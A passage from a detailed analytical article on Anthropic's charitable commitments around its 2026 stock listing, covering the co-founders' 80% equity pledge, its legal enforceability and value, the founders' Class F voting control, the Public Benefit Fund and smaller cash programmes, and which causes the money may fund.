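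The remaining return to shareholders is the public benefit itself. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is built into how the founders believe the company should be run. Investors knew they were buying into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may accept lower returns for the sake of its stated purpose. But that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, and employees choose where their matched shares go. A gift to an AI safety institute fits the purpose well, while a gift to a food bank has no obvious connection with it, even though it benefits the public. The company could probably better defend the food bank gift under the general power Delaware gives every corporation to donate to charity.

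Shareholders who think the match too generous have few ways to stop it. The co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote. Delaware law requires investors who sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties to together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. A fund can easily meet that threshold, but courts give wide latitude to directors who are informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

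Investors can also respond by paying less for the stock. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so because of the company's public benefit status. Any such discount didn't keep Anthropic from selling its shares above the banks' advertised range more than three weeks after the S-1 became public.

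## The co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares

Unlike the employee match, the co-founders' pledge involves only existing shares, so it does not dilute Anthropic's other shareholders. At the listing price of $83, the pledged shares are worth about $112 billion, more than twice the value of the shares Anthropic has reserved for the match. However, no founder is legally required to carry out the pledge.

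### Who made the pledge

The seven founders hold nearly equal stakes. Lichtenberg took these counts from the ownership table in the S-1, which gives holdings as of 30 September 2026:

| Co-founder | Role at Anthropic | Shares (millions) | 80% of them (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | 195.3 |
| Chris Olah | Leads research into how AI models work internally | 242.9 | 194.3 |
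| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | 193.9 |
| Jack Clark | Heads the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society | 242.3 | 193.8 |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | 193.1 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | 192.5 |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | 185.4 |

Each count includes about 640,000 restricted stock units due to vest by late November, about 2.2 million stock options, and shares held in trusts. Daniela Amodei's count also includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse and presumably aren't covered by the pledge.

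Each co-founder made a separate pledge. If one changed their mind, charities would lose about $16 billion at the listing price, but the other six pledges would stand.

People often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder too, and Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began. But Mann does not belong to the company through which the other seven control their special voting share. Anthropic also excludes Mann from the term "co-founders" in the S-1, so the pledge as stated there doesn't cover Mann's stock. The ownership table omits Mann, so outsiders don't know how large Mann's stake is. It is unclear whether Mann can use the employee match, which excludes the co-founders.

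### Dario Amodei's argument about concentrated wealth

Dario Amodei explained the reasons for the pledge in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His economic worry was that AI could make a few people so rich that society stops working. Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion was already larger than John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, and Amodei stressed that this had happened before AI had most of its effect on the economy (Fortune, 2026). He warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions", which would give their owners outsize political influence (Fortune, 2026).

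In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concludes that rich people have an obligation to help. Many of them, especially in technology, now regard philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, an attitude he calls cynical. His counterexamples are the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV, which together have saved tens of millions of lives. Taxpayers fund PEPFAR, so it is better evidence that well-spent money saves lives than that private donors spend it well.

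The essay also cites Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie, who felt they owed something to the society that had made them rich. In a passage that the blog *soup of numbers and operations* quotes, Amodei writes that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

The pledge would only partly reduce the concentration of wealth. At $83 a share, a typical founder would go from about $20 billion to about $4 billion, which is a large sacrifice but would still leave seven multibillionaires. The pledge covers only about 7% of Anthropic's stock, and none of the fortunes people make at other AI companies. Amodei doesn't claim that charity is enough, and his essay also argues for progressive taxation.

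Another objection is that donors can keep much of their influence over money after giving it away. The political philosopher Rob Reich has argued that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that voters cannot hold to account. This objection is strongest if the founders put their shares into foundations they run, and weaker if they give them outright to independent charities.

### From "wealth" to "personal equity"

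In the January essay, Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". The essay appears to be the first public statement of the pledge, although the past tense suggests the founders had agreed on it earlier. By October the wording was different. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to the S-1, each founder has promised to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity" in the company to philanthropy. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) reports that the founders' letter published with the listing documents also refers to personal equity.

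For now, the two versions of the pledge come to nearly the same amount, because Anthropic stock must make up almost all of the founders' wealth. They will diverge as the founders sell stock and acquire other assets, because only a pledge of wealth covers houses, cash and investments in other companies.

Lake cites a report that Clark planned to sell 3.4 million shares in the listing. That is almost exactly a seventh of the 23.6 million that existing shareholders sold, so the seven founders may well have divided the whole sale equally. If so, each received about $280 million before tax. Under the January wording, 80% of the after-tax proceeds should eventually go to charity, but under the October wording the founders might not have to give any of the money away.

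The number of shares pledged depends on when the 80% is measured. Suppose a founder has 240 million shares and sells 40 million before giving any away. If the pledge covers 80% of the original holding, charities should receive 192 million shares. If it covers 80% of what is left, they should receive 160 million. The published wording fits either reading, and the difference is worth about $2.7 billion at the listing price.

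A founder who gives away 192 million of their 240 million shares next year will have kept the October promise in full, even if the other 48 million then triple in value. If they had promised 80% of their wealth instead, they might feel bound to give more.

The verb also changed, from "donate" to "dedicate". A founder could dedicate shares to philanthropy by moving them into a limited liability company that they own. Some technology billionaires use this structure because it can invest in businesses and pay for political advocacy as well as make grants. Sataua lists charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds and other philanthropic vehicles as possible routes.

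Under the newer wording, the founders have promised somewhat less than the January essay implied, but outsiders can more easily check whether they deliver. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for a private person's wealth, but directors and senior executives of listed US companies must report gifts of their company's stock, generally within two business days. Anyone will be able to add up what Dario and Daniela Amodei have given, and probably what most of the other co-founders have given too.

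### Why the pledge is not legally binding

In the S-1, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and says they are not legally binding. Canelakes reports that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. Undecided amounts are somewhat inconsistent with a stated figure of 80%, so that figure is best read as a target.

US courts do not usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. A contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and the recipient of a gift gives nothing. Charities can still enforce some pledges:

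- **An exchange.** A university might agree to name a building after a donor in return for $100 million, which makes the promise part of a bargain.
- **Reliance.** A hospital might borrow money and start building because a donor promised to pay. A court can then hold the donor to the promise to prevent an injustice.
- **A signed pledge to a charity.** Courts in a few states will enforce one even if the charity can't show that it relied on the money.

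In all of these cases, a particular charity can sue. The founders have named no charity in their pledge, so none could show that the money was meant for it. Anthropic's shareholders would have no stronger claim, because the founders promised them nothing, and investors who read in the prospectus that the pledges were revocable could hardly argue that Anthropic had misled them.

A founder who wanted to be bound to the pledge would do better to transfer the shares than to sign a stronger promise. A gift to a donor-advised fund, a foundation or an irrevocable charitable trust is final, and the founder can decide later which causes the money supports. The limits on selling and transferring stock after the listing may delay such a gift, but they are temporary.

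A founder can have good reasons to keep a pledge informal. Suppose a founder signed a binding agreement to pay a university $1 billion, and the founder's private foundation then paid it. US tax law would treat the foundation as having paid the founder's personal debt, and the founder would owe penalty taxes for self-dealing. Rich donors therefore often describe their plans as intentions, even when they fully expect to carry them out. This risk is a reason to avoid binding agreements with individual charities, but it doesn't explain why an owner would keep shares in a personal account instead of giving them to a foundation outright.

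A founder's divorce or death could also prevent an informal pledge from being fulfilled. In California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, stock that a person earns while married generally belongs to both spouses, and neither may give it away without the other's written consent. A divorce could therefore give half of a founder's stake to a spouse who had made no pledge. If a founder died before giving the shares away or leaving them to charity in a will, the heirs would be free to keep them.

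Anthropic nevertheless counts the pledge in its total giving. Lake reports the company's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go "to the public good" through the pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the employee match. Based on the mid-2026 share count, about 8 of those 20 percentage points come from the seven founders' promises, which they can withdraw.

### What has already moved

The ownership table lists only one gift by a founder, the 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei gave to donor-advised funds and still votes by proxy. These shares are about 2% of what he pledged and about a third of 1% of what all seven founders pledged.

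The founders may have given away more than this. A company's ownership table counts the shares a person can vote or sell, whoever owns them, and Amodei's donated shares appear in it only because of the proxy agreements. If another founder gave shares to charity and kept no power to vote or sell them, the table would not include those shares in that founder's total.

Six of the founders hold stakes within 1.5% of one another, so probably none of them has made a very large gift that the others did not. McCandlish holds about 10 million fewer shares than the average for the other six, which could reflect a gift, a sale or a smaller initial stake. Even if the whole difference was a gift, it would be only about 5% of what McCandlish has pledged. This comparison would not reveal gifts that all seven made in similar amounts.

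If the founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in the listing, they sold about five times as many shares as Amodei is known to have donated. Both numbers are tiny compared with the founders' holdings, so the comparison is weak evidence of their intentions. But very little of the pledge has become irrevocable so far.

### What the pledge is worth

The founders' 1.69 billion shares would produce the following sums, before any adjustments:

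| Share price | All seven stakes | 80% of them | Average gift per founder | Average kept per founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (Series H, spring 2026) | $99.3 billion | $79.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83.00 (listing) | $139.9 billion | $111.9 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | $204.0 billion | $163.2 billion | $23.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

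These values can change quickly. On the morning of 4 December the stock reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 in New York, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That drop cut the pledge's value by about $13 billion. On 25 November, when the stock was at its low of $73.85 according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), the pledge was worth just under $100 billion.

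#### Why these figures are a little too high

The table counts stock options as shares without subtracting the cost of exercising them, which the S-1's ownership table does not list. The effect is small because options make up less than 1% of each stake. Even if the options were worthless, the pledge would lose about $1 billion of its $112 billion value at the listing price.

Share sales in the listing have a similar effect. If all 23.6 million shares came from the founders, and the pledge applies only to shares they still hold, the pledge shrinks by another $1.6 billion. Restricted stock units reduce the total slightly more, because companies commonly withhold part of each award to cover income tax.

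Tax on sales could matter far more. The founders' shares cost them almost nothing, so nearly the whole sale price would be a taxable gain. At the top rates, federal and California taxes together can take about 37% of a gain. If the founders sold all the pledged shares at $83 and gave away only what was left after those taxes, charities would receive about $70 billion instead of $112 billion. Deductions for the gifts would recover part of that loss, but the founders have a strong financial reason to avoid it by donating shares instead of cash.

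If they do, the $112 billion is only about 2% or 3% more than the value of what they have promised at the listing price. The amount charities could raise by selling the stock is less certain, because the pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, more than the whole public offering in November, and selling that many quickly would probably push the price down.

#### "Billions" at a $1 trillion valuation

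In June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, which corresponds to the $58.90 share price. At that price the pledge was worth $79 billion, or about $11 billion per founder. Some reports have suggested that the founders could give away "billions" once Anthropic passed a value of $1 trillion. That is true but greatly understates the amount, since the pledge would still be worth $2 billion if the company were worth only about $27 billion.

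The word "once" is more misleading than "billions" because the pledge has no threshold. When Anthropic passed $1 trillion, the founders became able to give more on paper, but they took on no new obligation. The listing then locked up most of their stock for up to a year.

### Why giving the shares away need not cost the founders control

At most companies, a founder who gives away 80% of their shares also loses the votes attached to them. Mark Zuckerberg faced this problem at Facebook after promising in 2015 to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime. In 2016 the company proposed a new class of nonvoting shares, which would have let him donate stock and stay in control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

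Anthropic's founders don't have this problem, because their control comes from the single Class F share and does not depend on how many ordinary shares they own. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. Anthropic issued it to the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders, just before the listing closed. As Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, nobody can outvote them.

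Sataua reports that a founder remains a member of the LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. For someone with 240 million shares, the minimum is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the listing price. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have 48 million shares, ten times the minimum.

All seven co-founders could give away 98% of their stock, rather than the 80% they pledged, and still hold the majority of the general vote while owning less than 0.2% of Anthropic between them. They lose control only if the LLC has fewer than three members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four founders could therefore give away all their shares, and the other three would still control the vote.

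This arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep. Founders who would lose control by donating their shares have a strong reason to wait, perhaps for decades, but Anthropic's founders don't have that reason. The pledge also requires less sacrifice than it would at a company where votes go with the shares.

The pledge is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument that AI's leaders should give up power as well as wealth, because it covers only wealth. In an interview that Fortune reported in February, Dario Amodei admitted he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the AI industry. Nine months later, as Zinner notes, the listing increased the founders' voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects four of the seven directors, although Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. The founders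 might reply that they need their majority to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety. That is a serious argument for keeping the Class F share, but it is also an argument for keeping power that the essay says AI's leaders should give up.

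## The company's own gifts: the Public Benefit Fund and cash grants

Anthropic also makes its own gifts. The largest by far is the 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund, worth $70.3 billion at the listing price of $83 and $102.5 billion at the close on 3 December. In 2026 the company promised a total of $400 million, apparently in cash, to three smaller programmes.

Unlike the employee match, the Fund does not depend on employees' donations, and Anthropic will choose who receives its shares. People often confuse the two because Anthropic supplies the shares for both. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments includes both but not the co-founders' pledge. The Fund makes up just over half of that total.

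### Shares that stay inside the company

Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, which is a limited liability company. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as an entity "within the company". No charity has received any of the Fund's shares.

Other shareholders haven't paid for the Fund yet either. A company's accounts normally exclude its own shares while a subsidiary holds them. The expense and the dilution come later, when the Fund gives shares away or sells them to pay for grants.

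The 5% commitment required stockholders' approval. They had presumably given it by 26 October, because Canelakes, citing the S-1, reports that the company had contributed the shares. The listing has since reduced the Fund's holding to about 4.6% of fully diluted shares.

The shares appear to be nonvoting Class N stock. The class matters little for now, because Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary.

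Setting shares aside in a Fund, rather than donating them one gift at a time, gives Anthropic a budget for donations and a publicly stated amount that would be embarrassing to abandon. But the legal protection for those shares may be weak. The sole owner of an LLC can usually rewrite its operating agreement or dissolve it, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the Fund's agreement. Unless that agreement prevents it, the company could take the shares back. Dario Amodei cannot take back the 4.6 million shares he gave to donor-advised funds.

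### What the money is for

In its announcement, Anthropic gives two examples of how it might use the Fund: large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct distributions to "specific populations". Its main example of a problem is that AI could create enormous wealth while making many workers' lives less stable. The company thinks this may call for something bolder than the research it already pays for. Olson notes that Anthropic has not said what that would be, or whether it would pay affected workers directly.

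If the Fund could sell all its stock at $83, it could make a one-time payment of $10,000 each to about 7 million people, or roughly 4% of the American workforce. That would be huge for a private programme but small compared with a government benefit. Holding Anthropic stock makes some sense because it would probably be worth most if AI became extremely profitable, which is also when many workers might need help. But if a rival's AI displaced those workers, the Fund could lose value when more people needed its money.

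Anthropic has said it will not use the Fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, the only firm limit it has announced. Its $40 million in gifts this year to Public First Action, an AI policy group, are therefore separate from the Fund.

Anthropic has not announced who will run the Fund, who will choose the recipients or when the first grants will go out. Canelakes reports that the company plans to disclose more about governance and valuation milestones in the coming months.

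### How the Fund could grow

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the Fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, according to Canelakes. With a listing price of $83, the first step would come at $124.50 a share. The stock's record high, $124.17 on 4 December, was 33 cents short.

Under the announcement, any addition is at the board's discretion. The directors could add nothing even if the stock passed $124.50, and a charity would have no claim to the extra shares.

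At the first step, the Fund would receive 2% of the fully diluted shares after the listing, or about 367 million shares, worth $45.7 billion at $124.50 each. It would then hold 1.21 billion shares worth $151 billion. With the added shares, a 50% rise in the share price would have more than doubled the value of the Fund's holding.

The directors could defend such an addition to investors fairly easily. An investor with $10,000 of stock at the listing price would have $15,000 at the first step. The extra shares would eventually cost that investor about $300, or 6% of the gain.

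The later steps are harder to predict, because "every 50% increase" has two possible meanings. Each step could add half of the original $83, or each could be 50% higher than the one before:

| Step | Fund's stake if the board adds 2% each time | Price if steps are equal | Price if steps compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | $124.50 | $124.50 |
| 2 | 9% | $166.00 | $186.75 |
| 3 | 11% | $207.50 | $280.13 |
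| 4 | 13% | $249.00 | $420.19 |
| 5 | 15% | $290.50 | $630.28 |

With the current number of shares, Anthropic would be worth about $5.3 trillion at the fifth step on the first reading and $11.6 trillion on the second. The stakes in the table are the original 5% plus 2%, with no adjustment for dilution from new shares.

It also matters whether Anthropic measures its total value or its share price. The two sales of new shares in November raised the total value by about 8% without raising the share price. It is unclear how long the increase must last. The stock rose by more than 60% in the eight days after its low on 25 November, so a rule based on a single day's price could give a very different result from one based on a six-month average.

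### What company ownership allows

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) charity so it could switch between forms of giving. A charity can also pay individuals, but it has to select them on charitable grounds, such as poverty or a disaster. The Fund could pay everyone in an occupation that AI had disrupted, including people who were still comfortably off. It could also invest in a business that retrains those workers.

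The Fund also avoids two rules for private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company. The first requires them to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, or about $3.5 billion for a foundation with $70.3 billion of Anthropic stock. The Fund doesn't have to distribute anything. The second rule limits how much of a business a foundation and its insiders can own together. Because the co-founders control most of Anthropic's votes, a foundation set up by the company would probably have to sell most of such a large stake within about five years, whereas the Fund can keep its shares indefinitely.

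Anthropic gets no charitable deduction for moving shares into the Fund, its own subsidiary, and would get none for later payments to people who are not a charitable cause. But a company generally owes no tax when it sells its own stock. The same should apply to the Fund if tax law treats it as part of Anthropic, as is usual for a wholly owned LLC. The Fund could then spend all the proceeds of a sale.

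### Independence from the donor

A charity's directors must put its charitable purpose first, while Anthropic's directors must also consider the financial interests of its stockholders. If the Fund had to choose between two equally good retraining programmes, one of which taught people to use Claude, Anthropic, unlike an independent charity, would have a financial reason to prefer that one.

Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, raised a broader objection in June, before the Fund existed. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that she thinks the public, not AI companies, should define what those companies owe society, and that she doubts any of them would willingly set aside enough to support everyone affected by AI.

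Anthropic's best answer to this objection is probably the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic says in the S-1 that the trustees' expertise includes public policy and social enterprise. The Trust gives the Fund more distance from investors than it would have at an ordinary company. But the trustees don't choose the grants, and the directors they elect still have to consider stockholders. An outside committee with the final say over grants would answer the objection better.

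Public scrutiny may also be limited, because an LLC, unlike a private foundation, does not have to publish an annual tax return that lists its grants. Anthropic's accounts as a listed company should show the total cost of the Fund's giving, but they need not name every recipient.

### Comparison with the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic owns its Fund, whereas a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The Foundation holds about 26% of the company and can appoint its board, Olson reports.

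Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That estimate looks out of date, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that valuation, a 26% stake is worth about $222 billion, roughly three times the value of the Fund's stock at the listing price.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it gave the OpenAI Foundation a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Anthropic's Fund could receive more stock after a rise of only 50%, but it isn't entitled to any.

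The OpenAI Foundation both oversees OpenAI and holds its stock. Anthropic separates these roles, giving the Trust power over the board and the Fund the stock. OpenAI's arrangement protects the charity much more, because the company cannot simply take the money back. But it also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly, which Anthropic's trustees do not have.

The OpenAI Foundation may be less independent than its legal form suggests. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of its directors also sat on the OpenAI company's board, so they had to switch between protecting the charity and running the business that supplies most of its wealth. Still, the directors have a legal duty to the charity's purpose that state attorneys general can enforce, whereas nobody has an equivalent duty to Anthropic's Fund.

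### The three cash commitments

Anthropic's three other commitments in 2026 are far smaller. Together they are worth as much as the Fund gains or loses when the share price changes by 47 cents.

| Programme | Amount | Who receives the money | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Outside researchers | 10 June 2026 |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | Fellows and the nonprofits that host them | June 2026 |
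| Bay Area grants | $50 million | A donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation | 10 November 2026 |

The $200 million for research on AI and jobs is company money, unconnected to the employee match or the co-founders' pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that it would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies, although early descriptions had made it sound like aid for displaced workers. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, confirms that the money is for outside research into how to prepare society for AI's economic effects.

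Some of this research will take place in workplaces. Anthropic's *Economic Futures* proposes field experiments on which ways of working with AI help people build expertise, and on whether giving workers a say changes the results. It also calls the existing evidence on retraining mixed and asks whether promising programmes could expand quickly. Trial participants might benefit directly, but the trials will mainly produce evidence for governments and employers to act on. If the Public Benefit Fund later pays for large retraining programmes, this research could help it choose them.

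**Claude Corps**, which is also separate from the match and the pledge, is a fellowship that places 1,000 people at nonprofits for a year to help those organisations use AI. CodePath, a nonprofit that helps first-generation and low-income students get technology jobs, runs the programme. Applicants do not need a particular degree. According to Gamboa, Anthropic pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits.

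The grants to 400 hosts come to only $4 million. That leaves about $146,000 per fellow for pay, training, administration and any credits that Anthropic counts towards the total. Nonprofits receive most of the gift as staff time, which could be valuable to a small charity that cannot afford to hire anyone with technical skills. The staff are trained in Anthropic's own product, and some nonprofits may become paying customers when the free credits run out. Anthropic plans to evaluate the programme after its first year and then decide whether to continue it.

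The $50 million Anthropic committed to Bay Area nonprofits is separate from the match and the pledge, and a company spokesperson told TechCrunch that it did not come from the Public Benefit Fund either. The first four grants total $500,000, or 1% of the commitment.

According to San Francisco Foundation (2026), those grants go to the SF-Marin Food Bank, the free-meals provider GLIDE, the Interfaith Winter Shelter and a toy programme run by the city's firefighters. The law sets no deadline, but the plan is to grant all the money by the end of 2027, which will require the foundation to distribute an average of about $3.6 million a month.

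## Which causes the money goes to

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money donated by Anthropic's employees and co-founders goes to each cause. The company has not published a breakdown, in the S-1 or elsewhere. The charities that run donor-advised funds list the grants they pay, but not which donor recommended each one. Anthropic has said it will report on the Public Benefit Fund's activities, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), but it does not appear to have promised a similar report on the shares its staff give away.

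The available evidence suggests that global health and AI safety will probably be the main recipients, with less going to animal welfare. This evidence consists of a few recorded gifts, some remarks by donors, and many forecasts, mostly from journalists and organisations that hope to receive money.

### Gifts on record

Most of the money that outsiders can trace from a named donor or group to a recipient is political. In May 2026, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

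Employees have given smaller amounts. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported, based on federal election records, that Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians: Alex Bores of New York, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

The clearest charitable gift on record is $10,000 that Dario Amodei gave to a vaccine charity as a student. Together, these gifts come to about $1.4 million, and more than 99% of that is political. This is weak evidence of how the donors divide their money, because American campaigns must disclose the names and employers of their larger donors, while charities can usually keep donors' names private. The total is also less than 0.01% of the $23 billion in stock that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged.

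The 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei has put into donor-advised funds are worth hundreds of times as much as all these gifts. It is not public which charities have benefited or will benefit from the shares.

### Dario Amodei's donation to VillageReach

In June 2010, the charity evaluator GiveWell published *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, which explained how Amodei chose where to give $10,000. He was then a physics graduate student at Princeton. He had been giving to organisations in the developing world since 2006 and had found GiveWell in 2008.

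Amodei narrowed the choice to VillageReach, which improved the delivery of childhood vaccines to clinics, and Stop TB, which supplied governments with tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach averted an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB averted a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei thought adults were capable of deeper experiences and relationships than infants, and judged an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse. Since Stop TB mainly treated adults, that made it two to three times as cost-effective by his values.

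He gave the money to VillageReach anyway. He considered execution most important, meaning everything that could go wrong between the donation and the patient. VillageReach's work involved few steps, and he could check whether vaccines reached the clinic, stayed cold and were given to children. Stop TB handed drugs to governments, and he could not see what happened after that. He also wanted to reward a small charity for careful work, hoping others would notice. At $545 per death prevented, his $10,000 would have saved about 18 children, and he hoped for 20.

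Olson reports that in 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, quoted the remark about adults and infants on X as an example of the company's "insane beliefs". Quoted alone, the remark is misleading about the donation, because Amodei rejected the charity that the comparison favoured and chose the one that mainly saved infants and children.

Commenters on the post disagreed about this view at the time too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, cited research in which the public also valued a young adult's life above a newborn's. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that counting the years of life lost would still favour saving children.

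The post is good evidence of how Amodei thinks about giving, but weaker evidence of what he will fund now. He has spent most of the years since working on AI. His January 2026 essay cited the lives saved by the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, so he still seems to care about global health. But his share of the co-founders' pledge is about 1.6 million times as large as his gift to VillageReach, and a small charity with a simple task could use very little of that money.

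### What the other co-founders have said

Jared Kaplan's interest in the subject also goes back to his time as a doctoral student, when he and Amodei shared a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and spent the ride discussing how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. Kaplan told the story at a Hertz Foundation discussion in April 2025, according to ABC News, and joked about how much "largesse" the two students had to hand out. In telling it, he did not mention which causes he prefers.

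Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. Her husband is Karnofsky, who also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic that January to work on safety strategy. His views are not evidence of hers, but he may well have a say in her giving.

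Jack Clark and Dario Amodei have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, according to Transformer. Signers promise to give at least 10% of their income to charities that they believe use money effectively. They can choose any cause, so readers can't tell from the pledge whether Clark prefers malaria nets or AI safety research. Clark's job as Anthropic's head of public benefit may bring influence over the company's gifts, but it doesn't show which causes Clark supports personally.

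Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish do not appear to have publicly named a cause. Dario Amodei is therefore the only one of the seven co-founders with a clear record of personally giving to a particular charitable cause, and that record is from 2010.

### The planned gift to Trump Accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that an Anthropic founder would make a large donation within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not name the founder or the amount, and EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the gift will be in cash or stock and which children will benefit. There may be more than one donor, since ABC News refers to "at least one"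 of the co-founders.

Any American child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, which a parent or guardian manages. The money goes into funds that track broad US stock indexes. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and others can add to that.

A general gift to the programme would fail the usual tests of effective altruism by a wide margin. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets out its test for global health and wellbeing grants, which requires each dollar to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar for a child in an American family with about that income would do roughly a thousandth of the good required. A gift aimed at the poorest American children would do more good but still fall far short.

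The donor may have had other aims. One could be to spread wealth more widely, since these accounts give children a small stake in the stock market and Amodei worried in his January essay that AI would concentrate wealth. Another could be to win goodwill in Washington by giving to a programme named after the president. Both explanations are guesses, because the donor's name and reasons are not known.

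### What is known about employees' choices

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the causes that Anthropic's employees support. A few have identified themselves with effective altruism. Benjamin Mann, whose shares the co-founders' pledge does not cover, wrote a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Amanda Askell, an early employee, signed the Giving What We Can Pledge. Dozens or even hundreds of other employees have almost certainly signed the same pledge, by Transformer's estimate.

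Conference registrations are a slightly better measure. *Transformer* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who may have gone to hire people. If Anthropic had about 2,500 employees then, those registered made up a little over 1% of its staff. Askell told *Wired* that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was not "a theme of the organization".

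Grantmakers have said little about money they have received from Anthropic staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Some of that money could have come from Anthropic employees, but the published figures don't separate them from other donors.

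### How the money may divide between causes

Forecasts of total giving are easier to find than forecasts of how it will be divided among causes. Gizmodo reports that analysts cited by *Wired* expect about $15 billion a year in extra donations from Anthropic alone, or 2.5% of American giving. That percentage is consistent with Canelakes's report that Americans gave $617 billion in 2025. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecasts tens of billions of dollars for effective-altruist causes, which it says include bed nets, AI safety and shrimp welfare.

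None of these forecasts includes a share for each cause, and Coefficient Giving, which talks to many of the likely donors, doesn't offer one either. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) lists the share of new philanthropy that will support global health and wellbeing as one of three "highly uncertain" quantities in its plans, along with the value of the donors' assets and the proportion they will give away soon. If one of the best-informed grantmakers can't estimate the split with confidence, there is reason to doubt a precise percentage from anyone else.

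Even a small share would be a great deal of money for most of these fields. At the listing price, employees' pledges and the company match total about $66 billion. A tenth of that is $6.6 billion, nearly 16 times what GiveWell granted in 2025.

#### AI safety

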